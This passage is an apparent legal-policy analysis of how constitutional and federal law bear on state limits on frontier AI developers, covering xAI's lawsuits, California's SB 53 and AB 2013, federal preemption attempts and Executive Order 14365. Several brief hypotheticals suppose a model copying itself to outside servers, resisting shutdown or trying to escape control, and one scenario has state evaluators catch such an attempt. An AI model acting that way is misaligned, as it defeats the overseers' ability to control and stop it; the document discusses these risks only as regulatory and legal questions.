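In the Minnesota case, Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September to block the state's ban on nude-image tools while the case continued, but he did not rule on interstate trade. Legislators had passed the ban by a combined 197 votes to 1, and xAI sued five days before it took effect. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), Frank wrote that xAI had waited so long that it probably didn't fear irreparable harm. He called the constitutional questions complex and left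 them for later, MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported. xAI's main complaint in the case is that Minnesota is violating its freedom of speech.

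## Do free speech and other constitutional rights protect AI developers from state limits?

A developer would probably have a strong First Amendment case against a law restricting the content of its model's output, and a weak one against a limit on computing power. Courts haven't settled whether training, releasing or running a model is speech, so either prediction could be wrong. Most state AI laws so far rely on disclosure, which raises a separate issue because the First Amendment also limits a state's power to make a company speak.

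### Is an AI model speech?

The oldest argument for protection comes from cases about computer code. In the 1990s, federal export rules required a license to post strong encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, challenged the rules. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never replaced it, so it isn't binding precedent. The Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), but added that courts must consider what the code makes a computer do.

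A developer that publishes a model's weights could rely on these cases, but the comparison between weights and source code isn't very close. A programmer can read source code and learn from it, while weights are billions of numbers that mean almost nothing to a reader until a computer runs them.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) might help a developer defend training. Vermont had restricted the use of pharmacy records in marketing drugs to doctors. The Supreme Court struck down the law, reasoning that creating and sharing information is speech. A developer could argue that training also creates information. But the Court also accepted that a state may regulate commerce or conduct even if this incidentally burdens speech, and California would describe a computing limit as that kind of regulation.

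The best precedent on running a model is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but a majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects other people's posts according to its own standards. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) extends this reasoning to AI developers, which choose the training data, set goals for the model's behavior and decide what it will refuse to answer. In a lawsuit against Colorado, xAI likewise argued that developing a model is expressive, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

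Barthold also argues that a law blocking a chatbot's answers might violate its users' rights, regardless of the company's own rights. The argument draws on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans request foreign political propaganda before the post office would deliver it. The Court protected the people who wanted to read the material, whatever rights its foreign authors had.

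Critics reply that speech requires a speaker. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argues that a model's output lacks human intent because statistical methods produce it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* cites a 2021 paper that made a similar point about language models. This objection is fairly persuasive when a model makes up a legal citation, which nobody at the company meant to write, but less so when a model refuses to tell racist jokes because its developer deliberately trained it to refuse.

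### What courts have said since 2025

The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her teenage son killed himself following conversations with a chatbot. The company asked Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. She refused in May 2025, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that "at this stage" left her room to change her mind.

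Conway also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", as AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reported. Her ruling therefore left chatbots with some protection. The free-speech group FIRE urged higher courts to step in, but the parties settled. OpenAI now faces a similar dispute with a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. She has argued that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

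A ruling on social media may be a better guide to how a California court would treat AI. A 2024 state law restricts feeds that choose posts for minors based on their past behavior, unless a parent consents. Meta, TikTok and Google argued that their feeds express a view about what each user will find interesting. Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the feeds probably don't express such a view. The software predicts which posts a user will like or watch without regard to what the posts mean, so a feed full of cat videos doesn't show that the company has a favorable opinion of cats. Davila contrasted the feeds with the companies' written rules against hate speech, which express a moral judgment.

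A chatbot partly resembles both, because its answers depend on what the user asks but its refusals often follow rules the developer wrote. If other judges adopted Davila's reasoning, they would probably treat a law about refusals as a restriction on speech, but not a law about the amount of computing used in training. His ruling is preliminary and doesn't bind them.

### When the state makes a company speak

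Strict scrutiny and intermediate scrutiny are two of the three main tests courts apply to laws that require disclosure. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny, the normal test for commercial speech, requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary.

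The easiest test for the state to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose the costs. Under the test, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it offers if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Many lower courts have extended the test to disclosure rules with other purposes, such as protecting health.

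The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. It found that the requirement would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny.

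*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which is closer to AI, concerned a California law that required social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that the state was forcing the companies to give opinions on contested subjects, applied strict scrutiny and found the requirements probably invalid. California later agreed not to enforce them.

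### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train their models. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected it. xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited summary the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries without suing, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

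Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which wasn't enough to stop enforcement before trial.

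xAI appealed. It wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief in support of relaxed review, which is notable because the institute usually defends speakers against the government. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Developers must still publish their summaries in the meantime.

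Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad victory for xAI could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the similar law in Illinois. It quotes a lawyer supporting California who expects the state to win but worries that companies could use such lawsuits to delay disclosure.

The Ninth Circuit made a broad victory less likely nine days before the hearing, when it ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. One law requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions. The court let California require figures for a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). It treated these figures as commercial speech and compared them to product warnings for investors. But it found that requiring figures for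 suppliers' and customers' emissions was probably unconstitutional, because those figures mostly concern what other people do.

The other climate law requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that this law probably fails strict scrutiny because it requires predictions about matters such as future legislation and reputational harm, along with value judgments on a political controversy. The ruling is preliminary, and a larger panel could still reconsider it. If it stands, it should help California defend AB 2013, which mostly requires facts about the developer's own work.

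### Which parts of SB 53 look exposed?

SB 53's incident reporting requirement looks safe from a free speech challenge because a developer reports something that happened with its own model, and sends the report to the state instead of publishing it. Requirements to disclose basic facts about a released model, such as its intended uses and the extent to which outside evaluators took part in testing it, also look safe. So does the duty to follow a published safety plan, since it mostly regulates conduct.

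The published risk assessments are more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. Whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe is a contested prediction about something that has never happened, so a developer could compare the duty to publish these assessments to the duty to publish climate-risk reports. California would answer that the developer is describing its own product, much as a drug company reports side effects, and remains free to conclude that the risk is negligible. That answer is decent, but the climate ruling makes it less secure than it looked in 2025. The published safety plans are open to the same challenge where they call for judgments about how much risk is acceptable.

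The summaries of risks from internal use are harder to classify. They don't help customers choose a product, because customers can't buy the in-house model. But SB 53 keeps the summaries out of public records, and PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Bernal distinguished laws that make companies address the public from laws that make them report to the government. A court might therefore be more lenient toward the requirement to submit these summaries.

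Lawmakers could reduce the risk by asking for numbers and test results instead of opinions. SB 27's requirement to report how a company allocates its computing power would be easier to defend than a requirement to write about the dangers of superintelligence.

### The four steps of restraint

If an activity isn't speech, the state usually needs only a rational reason to regulate it. The likely tests for each step would be:

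| Step | Likely test | Greatest legal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Intermediate scrutiny or *Zauderer* for facts, strict scrutiny for contested opinions | Forced predictions and value judgments |
| Testing | Rational basis or intermediate scrutiny | Tests of what a model says |
| Delay | Rational basis or intermediate scrutiny for a computing cap | Official permission to publish a model |
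| Stopping | The same, if the reason has nothing to do with the model's message | A total ban when a narrower rule would work |

A computing limit is easier to defend than a limit on output because it applies regardless of what a model's output expresses. Even if training counts as speech, a court would probably apply the intermediate scrutiny test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest. Under that test, the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. By contrast, a law banning chatbot output that criticizes vaccines would regulate speech because of its content, so it would face strict scrutiny and almost certainly fail.

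Developers could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that publishers used. The state exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few newspapers paid, and the Court reasoned that a state could use that kind of power to punish the press. AI developers need computing power roughly as newspapers need paper and ink, and a cap on the largest developers would also affect only a few companies. But big newspapers weren't more dangerous than small ones, whereas a cap on frontier research rests on the claim that the most capable models are the most dangerous. The state would need evidence for that claim. Its case would also be weaker if lawmakers said they wanted the cap because chatbots were too left-wing.

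A law can survive intermediate scrutiny even if it threatens to shut down a popular service. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an act of Congress that would ban TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data. A state couldn't count on as much deference, since the Court was reviewing a national-security judgment by Congress.

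A testing rule could also regulate information, for example if California banned any model that can explain how to make a virus deadlier. The state might still win if the rule were narrow and covered only biological weapons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied demanding scrutiny but still let Congress forbid people to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes. A vague ban on "harmful" answers would have little chance of surviving in court. Tests of whether a model can break into computers or resist being shut down are easier to justify, because they concern what a system does.

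AB 1's plan to place evaluators inside developers' offices also raises a Fourth Amendment issue. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker when police demand their guest records. A testing law could give developers a similar chance to contest inspections.

A rule requiring developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights could be a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official approval before speaking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-censorship system that didn't guarantee a prompt decision by a judge. An AI law would be less vulnerable to this challenge if it had clear criteria and short deadlines. SB 27's waiting period largely avoids the problem because it wouldn't delay a model's release.

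### Laws aimed at a few companies

The ban on bills of attainder, which Kaspersky Lab invoked against a purchasing rule, also limits ordinary regulation. A challenger must show that the law punishes it, not just singles it out. In *SeaRiver Maritime v. Mineta* (2002), the Ninth Circuit upheld an act of Congress that banned from Alaska's Prince William Sound any tanker that had spilled more than a million gallons of oil after 22 March 1989, two days before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there. The court reasoned that Congress was protecting the sound from a known risk, not punishing the ship's owner.

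California could probably defend a computing threshold that any company may cross or stay below. A short closed list, such as the three companies that had trained the largest models by the end of 2026, would be riskier because a company on it could do nothing to get off. The list might survive if those companies posed a special danger, but a court would look closely at whether voters or lawmakers wanted to punish them for past conduct.

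### Vague crimes

A criminal law is too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people stopped by police while loitering to show "credible and reliable" identification. The law left each officer to decide what that meant.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in a law when the penalty is only a fine than when it is criminal. Bernal rejected xAI's vagueness argument for now, partly because AB 2013 lists what a summary must contain. The December bills that would make developers criminally liable if a model escaped human control would have to explain what counts as an escape. A model that copies itself to an outside server might count, but one that ignores an instruction to stop writing might not. Requiring prosecutors to prove that an executive knew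 about the danger would also help the bills survive a vagueness challenge. The felonies in Oldham's initiative included lying to the state about a model's capabilities, which is much easier to define than an escape.

### Contracts, trade secrets and idle machines

The Contracts Clause forbids states to impair existing contracts, but courts strike down a law only if it substantially impairs a contract and isn't a reasonable way to serve a significant public purpose. In *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), the Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that gave homeowners more time to save their homes from foreclosure during the Depression. A temporary limit on AI research would be easier to defend than that law because it wouldn't change what a developer owed the owner of a data center, though it might make the computers the developer rented less useful. A law that excused the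 developer from paying would give the data center's owner a stronger claim.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and trade secrets can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the federal government might owe Monsanto compensation for revealing pesticide data the company had submitted under a promise of confidentiality. It owed nothing for data submitted without that promise. Courts now usually weigh the owner's financial loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the nature of the government's action.

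In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a takings claim against an Oregon law that requires drug makers to explain price increases. The state may publish the companies' trade secrets if the public interest requires it. Companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, and Oregon hadn't published any.

AB 2013 is more open to such a claim than SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before it became law, so their developers could say they had expected secrecy. But xAI had not shown Bernal which specific secrets AB 2013 would make it reveal, and that will be harder to show now that its rivals have published very general summaries.

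A developer whose chips stood idle because of a research cap could also ask for compensation, but it would probably lose. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer had built a brewery while beer was legal, and statewide prohibition made it nearly worthless for its original purpose. The Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing, because the state had only banned a use of his property that it considered harmful. AI chips keep more of their value than the brewery did, since a developer could use them to serve customers or rent them out. A long moratorium that left no profitable use for the chips would give the developer a better claim, and the state might have to pay for the losses even if the moratorium was lawful.

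## Can the federal government already block state AI rules?

Federal law currently does little to stop states from restricting frontier AI developers. Congress has not passed a statute overriding state AI laws, and President Trump's campaign against those laws doesn't appear to have led to a court ruling against any of them. Developers that work for the federal government have some extra protection from state rules, but mainly for that work.

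### How federal law displaces state law

Congress can expressly preempt state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws that relate to airlines' prices, routes or services. When state attorneys general tried to use their consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements, the Supreme Court held in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) that the act blocked them. Congress wanted airlines to set their own fares, so it had not replaced the state rules with federal price controls. Congress could likewise forbid states to limit AI research without imposing federal limits on that research.

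In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't override state law simply by telling state legislatures which laws they may pass. Congress has to regulate private companies or give them a right, as the Airline Deregulation Act does by leaving airlines free to set fares.

Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. Nuclear safety is the usual example. In 1976, California halted new nuclear plants until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court ruled in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) that only the federal government may regulate the plants' radiation safety. But it upheld the moratorium because California had an economic reason for it, the cost of having nowhere to put the waste. No comparable federal system exists for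 AI safety. If Congress created one, a state that capped AI research on safety grounds would have a weaker case than California did.

Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress intended. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her 1987 car had no airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices, so the Court held that a state-law duty to install airbags would obstruct the federal plan. A state AI testing rule could fail for the same reason if a federal agency had deliberately let developers choose their own tests, but no agency has done so.

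### The existing statutes that come closest

The Communications Act of 1934 lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulate telecommunications. Bullock argues that it gives the FCC no power over AI, which isn't a telecommunications service. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who supports preemption, calls the attempt to stretch the act this far a "Quixotic exercise in futility". California has already won a similar dispute. After the FCC repealed its rules against internet providers favoring some websites over others, it tried to stop states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency can't preempt state law in an area it has no authority to regulate. The Ninth Circuit followed that reasoning in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) and let California's rules stand.

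In August 2025, a federal judge relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act to strike down a California law that required large platforms to block deceptive AI-generated election content. Section 230 protects websites from liability for what other people post, and it expressly overrides inconsistent state laws. A chatbot's developer would have more trouble using it, because the developer's own model writes the answers. Section 230 also does not cover limits on training.

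The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, could be more powerful. It lets the president make companies fill government orders before other customers' orders, and it protects companies from damages and penalties for obeying. If the president used it to make a developer keep supplying a model, a state order to cut off that supply would conflict with federal law. But the president would have to give a definite order. In April 2020, Trump invoked the act to keep meat-packing plants open while local officials were closing some of them because of COVID-19. When the families of dead workers sued Tyson Foods, the company argued that it had been acting under federal direction. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), finding that the government had encouraged Tyson to stay open but never ordered it to.

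### Congress's attempts to preempt state laws

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to save this moratorium by tying it to federal funding. According to Bullock, in their final drafts they put broadband grants at risk only in states that accepted part of a new $500 million fund, and they tried to exempt laws on children's online safety. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate champion, voted to remove it.

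Republicans tried again that November, hoping to add a ban to the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress passed the bill without one. In June 2026, the White House and members of Congress discussed limiting state AI laws in exchange for support for a child-safety bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). That month, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also released the draft with a three-year ban (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

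Obernolte and Trahan are also behind the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the bill would leave state procurement alone. The bill could displace much of SB 53 and AB 1, but SB 27's research cap might survive because it doesn't obviously fall into any of those three areas.

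In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Her party will control both houses of Congress from January, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends that month, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Trump's order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after both attempts in Congress that year to block state AI rules had failed. An executive order can't preempt state law by itself, because it isn't one of the kinds of federal law that Article VI makes supreme. An agency's regulation can, but only if Congress has given the agency the necessary power.

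The Supreme Court enforced this limit against President George W. Bush in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens because officials had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. Bush ordered state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to follow his order, because Congress had never made such rulings binding on state courts.

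Trump's order, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore tells federal agencies to use the powers they already have:

| Part of the order | What agencies must do | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Litigation Task Force | Challenge state AI laws in court | In place since 9 January |
| List of "onerous" state laws | Commerce Department to publish it by 11 March | Apparently still missing |
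| Broadband grants | Make listed states ineligible for some of the money | No final conditions |
| Other grants | Consider similar conditions | No known loss of a grant over an AI law |
| FCC proceeding | Consider a national disclosure standard, after the list appears | Waiting for the list |
| Federal Trade Commission statement | Explain by 11 March when deception law preempts state AI laws | Proposal only |
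| Draft legislation | Recommend a national framework to Congress | Released in March, not enacted |

Under the order, the legislation that Trump's advisers were to draft should leave child safety, "AI compute and data center infrastructure", and "State government procurement and use of AI" to the states. That exemption applies only to the proposed legislation. It doesn't stop the Task Force from suing over a state contracting rule, or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous. It also covers only "otherwise lawful" state laws, so it wouldn't protect a purchasing ban that already violated federal law.

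"AI compute" probably does not cover a cap on research computing, though a supporter of SB 27 might argue that it does. The phrase appears beside data centers and permits, so it more naturally refers to where companies build and how they get electricity.

Bullock reports that a leaked draft of the order criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation. The final text left out both passages. He still thought the administration would probably target SB 53, but a year later the Justice Department does not appear to have sued California over it.

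### The Justice Department's cases

The Attorney General set up the Task Force in a 2026 Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the department still has to bring or join a case and persuade a judge to block a state law.

The Justice Department first tried this when it joined xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's AI discrimination law, the only state law Trump had named in his order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). According to Jenner & Block, the department argued that the law violated equal protection because it forced developers to discriminate by making them prevent unequal outcomes between groups, and because it allowed discrimination intended to promote diversity.

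On 14 May, before any judge had ruled on these arguments, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mostly on notices. According to Broadband Breakfast, the advocacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but Polis had long disliked the original law. Bullock notes that he had even supported federal preemption to get rid of it.

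In August, the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time in the company's challenge to Minnesota's nude-image ban. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views without making the government a party to the case. The judge still refused to block the ban.

Neither case concerned frontier safety. The department's argument in Colorado would not work against a computing cap, which has nothing to do with race or sex.

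### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has come closest to claiming that federal law already preempts a state AI law. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits businesses from deceiving consumers. In July 2026, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement applying this rule to AI. Announcing the vote, the FTC (2026) argued that federal law implicitly preempts a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict.

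The argument's premise is that users expect a chatbot to answer as accurately as it can. If a state pressures a developer into secretly distorting the answers, the developer deceives its users. The law firm Spencer Fane quotes the commission as writing that a state law requiring deception "obviously conflicts" with section 5.

That much is easy to accept, but few state laws require deception. Bullock points out that Colorado's original law did not require developers to produce false answers. A developer could also avoid deceiving anyone by explaining how its model works. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests that, as a fallback, the commission could argue that such laws are an obstacle to section 5 because they make hidden distortion more likely. This would be a very broad reading of section 5, since the FTC Act has no express preemption clause.

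Judges also don't have to accept an agency's opinion about preemption. In 2006, the Food and Drug Administration declared that its approval of a drug's label overrode state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court refused to defer to that opinion in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) and upheld a Vermont jury's award to a musician who had lost her arm after an injection. The Court presumes that Congress doesn't intend to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless Congress makes that intent clear.

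The FTC's theory poses little threat to frontier safety laws, even if judges accept it. Requiring a safety test or capping research doesn't make a model deceive users. A rule that a model must refuse to explain how to make a virus doesn't either, as long as the model refuses openly. According to Broadband Breakfast, the statement was still a proposal in late November.

### The threat to withhold money

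Bullock considers the funding conditions the part of the order most likely to influence states. They apply to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with about $42 billion for internet access. About $21 billion remains, and under the order states could lose the part meant for purposes other than building networks.

The Commerce Department was supposed to identify the offending states first. It had not published its list by 22 June (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) and does not appear to have done so since. In September, the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, released some of the $21 billion for new construction. StateScoop reported that the agency left the other uses to later guidance. States were still waiting at the end of that month (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

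No state appears to have lost money because of an AI law. But the delay leaves every state unsure what it will get, and that uncertainty alone may discourage legislators in states with poor internet access from supporting such a law.

If the NTIA refused to pay, states would have a reasonable case. Congress set the formula for dividing the money and said nothing about AI laws. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), conditions on federal grants must be clear, related to the purpose of the grant and not coercive. In November 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island struck down conditions that required states to help enforce immigration law to get transportation grants. But Bullock warns that the BEAD statute protects the NTIA's decisions unusually well. In many cases, a court can overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct.

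California could bear the loss more easily than most states. Its original BEAD allocation was about $1.86 billion and its construction grant is $1.42 billion, which leaves perhaps $440 million at risk in a state that spends more than $300 billion a year. The order's instruction on other grants is a bigger threat. Federal grants to state and local governments total roughly $1 trillion a year, and Bullock estimates that more than a quarter of that is discretionary, though Congress has probably not allowed agencies to withhold most of the discretionary money over AI laws.

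The administration has already used the construction grant against a different set of California rules. Dayen (2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*) reported that accepting the $1.42 billion would stop the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. California's utilities regulator sent a letter about the conditions, but it did not sway the NTIA (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). An agency could write a similar condition about AI laws, and a state that accepted it would give up its rules by contract, even if federal law did not preempt them.

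Federal pressure has not stopped states from passing AI laws. In the first half of 2026, 29 states enacted them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The article suggests that the pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws without dramatically reducing the number of laws.

### Developers with federal contracts

A state can't regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. This rule, called intergovernmental immunity, goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing the national bank. It applies without an act of Congress, so it already limits what states can do to frontier developers that work for federal agencies.

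The ban on discrimination is strict. Washington State had made workers' compensation easier to claim for people who fell ill after working for federal contractors at the Hanford nuclear site, but not for other workers in the state, including state employees. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law because it imposed costs on federal contractors that other employers didn't bear.

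A state also may not control how the federal government does its work, even by regulating a private company. In 2019, California banned privately run detention centers, although federal immigration officials relied almost entirely on such centers in the state. The Ninth Circuit held in *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) that the ban was probably unconstitutional as applied to immigration detention, because it would have let California override a federal decision about how to hold detainees.

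Licensing rules can have the same defect. Arkansas convicted a builder of working on an Air Force base without a state license. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956) because the license requirement let the state second-guess the federal government's choice of contractor. California would face this objection if it required a developer to get a state certificate before selling a model to the Pentagon.

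Federal contractors must obey many ordinary state laws. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Court let a state require liquor suppliers to label bottles meant for military bases and report their shipments, even though this made the liquor more expensive. SB 53's disclosure rules should be similarly safe because they apply to every large developer and don't stop a federal agency from using any model.

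Intergovernmental immunity also limits procurement bans. In *United States v. King County* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a Washington State county that had tried to keep companies leasing space at its airport from servicing deportation flights. The court rejected the county's argument that it was acting as a market participant. A purchasing ban aimed at military suppliers would probably lose for the same reason, for example if California refused to buy from developers that sell AI for autonomous weapons.

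### Foreign policy

A state law can also fail because it interferes with the president's dealings with other countries. In 1999, to help the families of Holocaust victims claim unpaid benefits, California required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. President Bill Clinton meanwhile agreed with Germany on a compensation fund and a voluntary process for settling claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down California's law by five votes to four. The agreement did not forbid such laws, but the majority thought California's threats interfered with the president's decision to use persuasion.

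The California law in *Garamendi* required only disclosure, so even a law as mild as SB 53 isn't automatically safe from this argument. But *Garamendi* depended on formal agreements with foreign governments, and the Court described that line of cases narrowly in *Medellín*. Trump's stated goal of American "dominance" in AI is not such an agreement. In 2020, a federal judge also rejected his first administration's foreign-policy challenge to California's carbon-trading arrangement with Quebec.

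The argument would be much stronger if the United States and China agreed to limit frontier training. A California cap stricter than the agreed limit could upset the agreement. It might also weaken the president's bargaining position during negotiations, because China would have less reason to make concessions for a slowdown that California had already imposed. The Court had a similar concern about Massachusetts's Burma law in *Crosby*.

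### When a federal agency uses a suspended model

Suppose AB 1 has become law, and state evaluators find that a San Francisco developer's model has tried to copy itself to outside servers. California's emergency office orders the developer to stop providing the model to anyone. The Navy uses the same model to plan ship repairs.

Intergovernmental immunity doesn't affect the order as it applies to private customers, so its validity there depends on the other constitutional rules. The order doesn't discriminate against the federal government, because it treats all customers alike, but it does deprive the Navy of a tool it has chosen. The Justice Department would compare the order to the detention ban in *GEO Group*. California could reply that it was regulating a dangerous product and that the Navy could switch to another model. The federal government would probably win an exemption for the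 Navy, particularly if replacing the model would disrupt its work.

The effect would also depend on where the model runs. If the Navy uses it through the developer's servers, the developer has to choose between obeying the state's order and fulfilling its federal contract until a court rules. If the Navy runs its own copy, the developer may be unable to turn it off, as Anthropic said of the Defense Department's copy of Claude. California can't order the Navy to turn it off either.

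The developer might then argue that the state can't stop it from training the next version either, since the Navy will want that too. This argument is much weaker, because selling a general product to the government doesn't turn all of a company's research into federal work. Otherwise any company could escape state law by signing a small defense contract. If the Navy were paying for a special model, California would probably have to leave that project alone, but it could still limit the developer's commercial research.

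California could avoid most of this dispute by exempting federal agencies' use of AI and work done specifically for those agencies. A court would block most of the regulation it gave up anyway. But the Navy's copy would still be dangerous, and only the federal government could order it shut down if it tried to escape.

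## Would developers comply, leave the state or withhold their products?

Frontier developers would almost certainly comply with another mild disclosure law. A limit on research, even a lawful one, could cost a company far more than disclosure does, which would give it good reason to look for ways to avoid the limit. Its options would depend on which activity triggers the rule.

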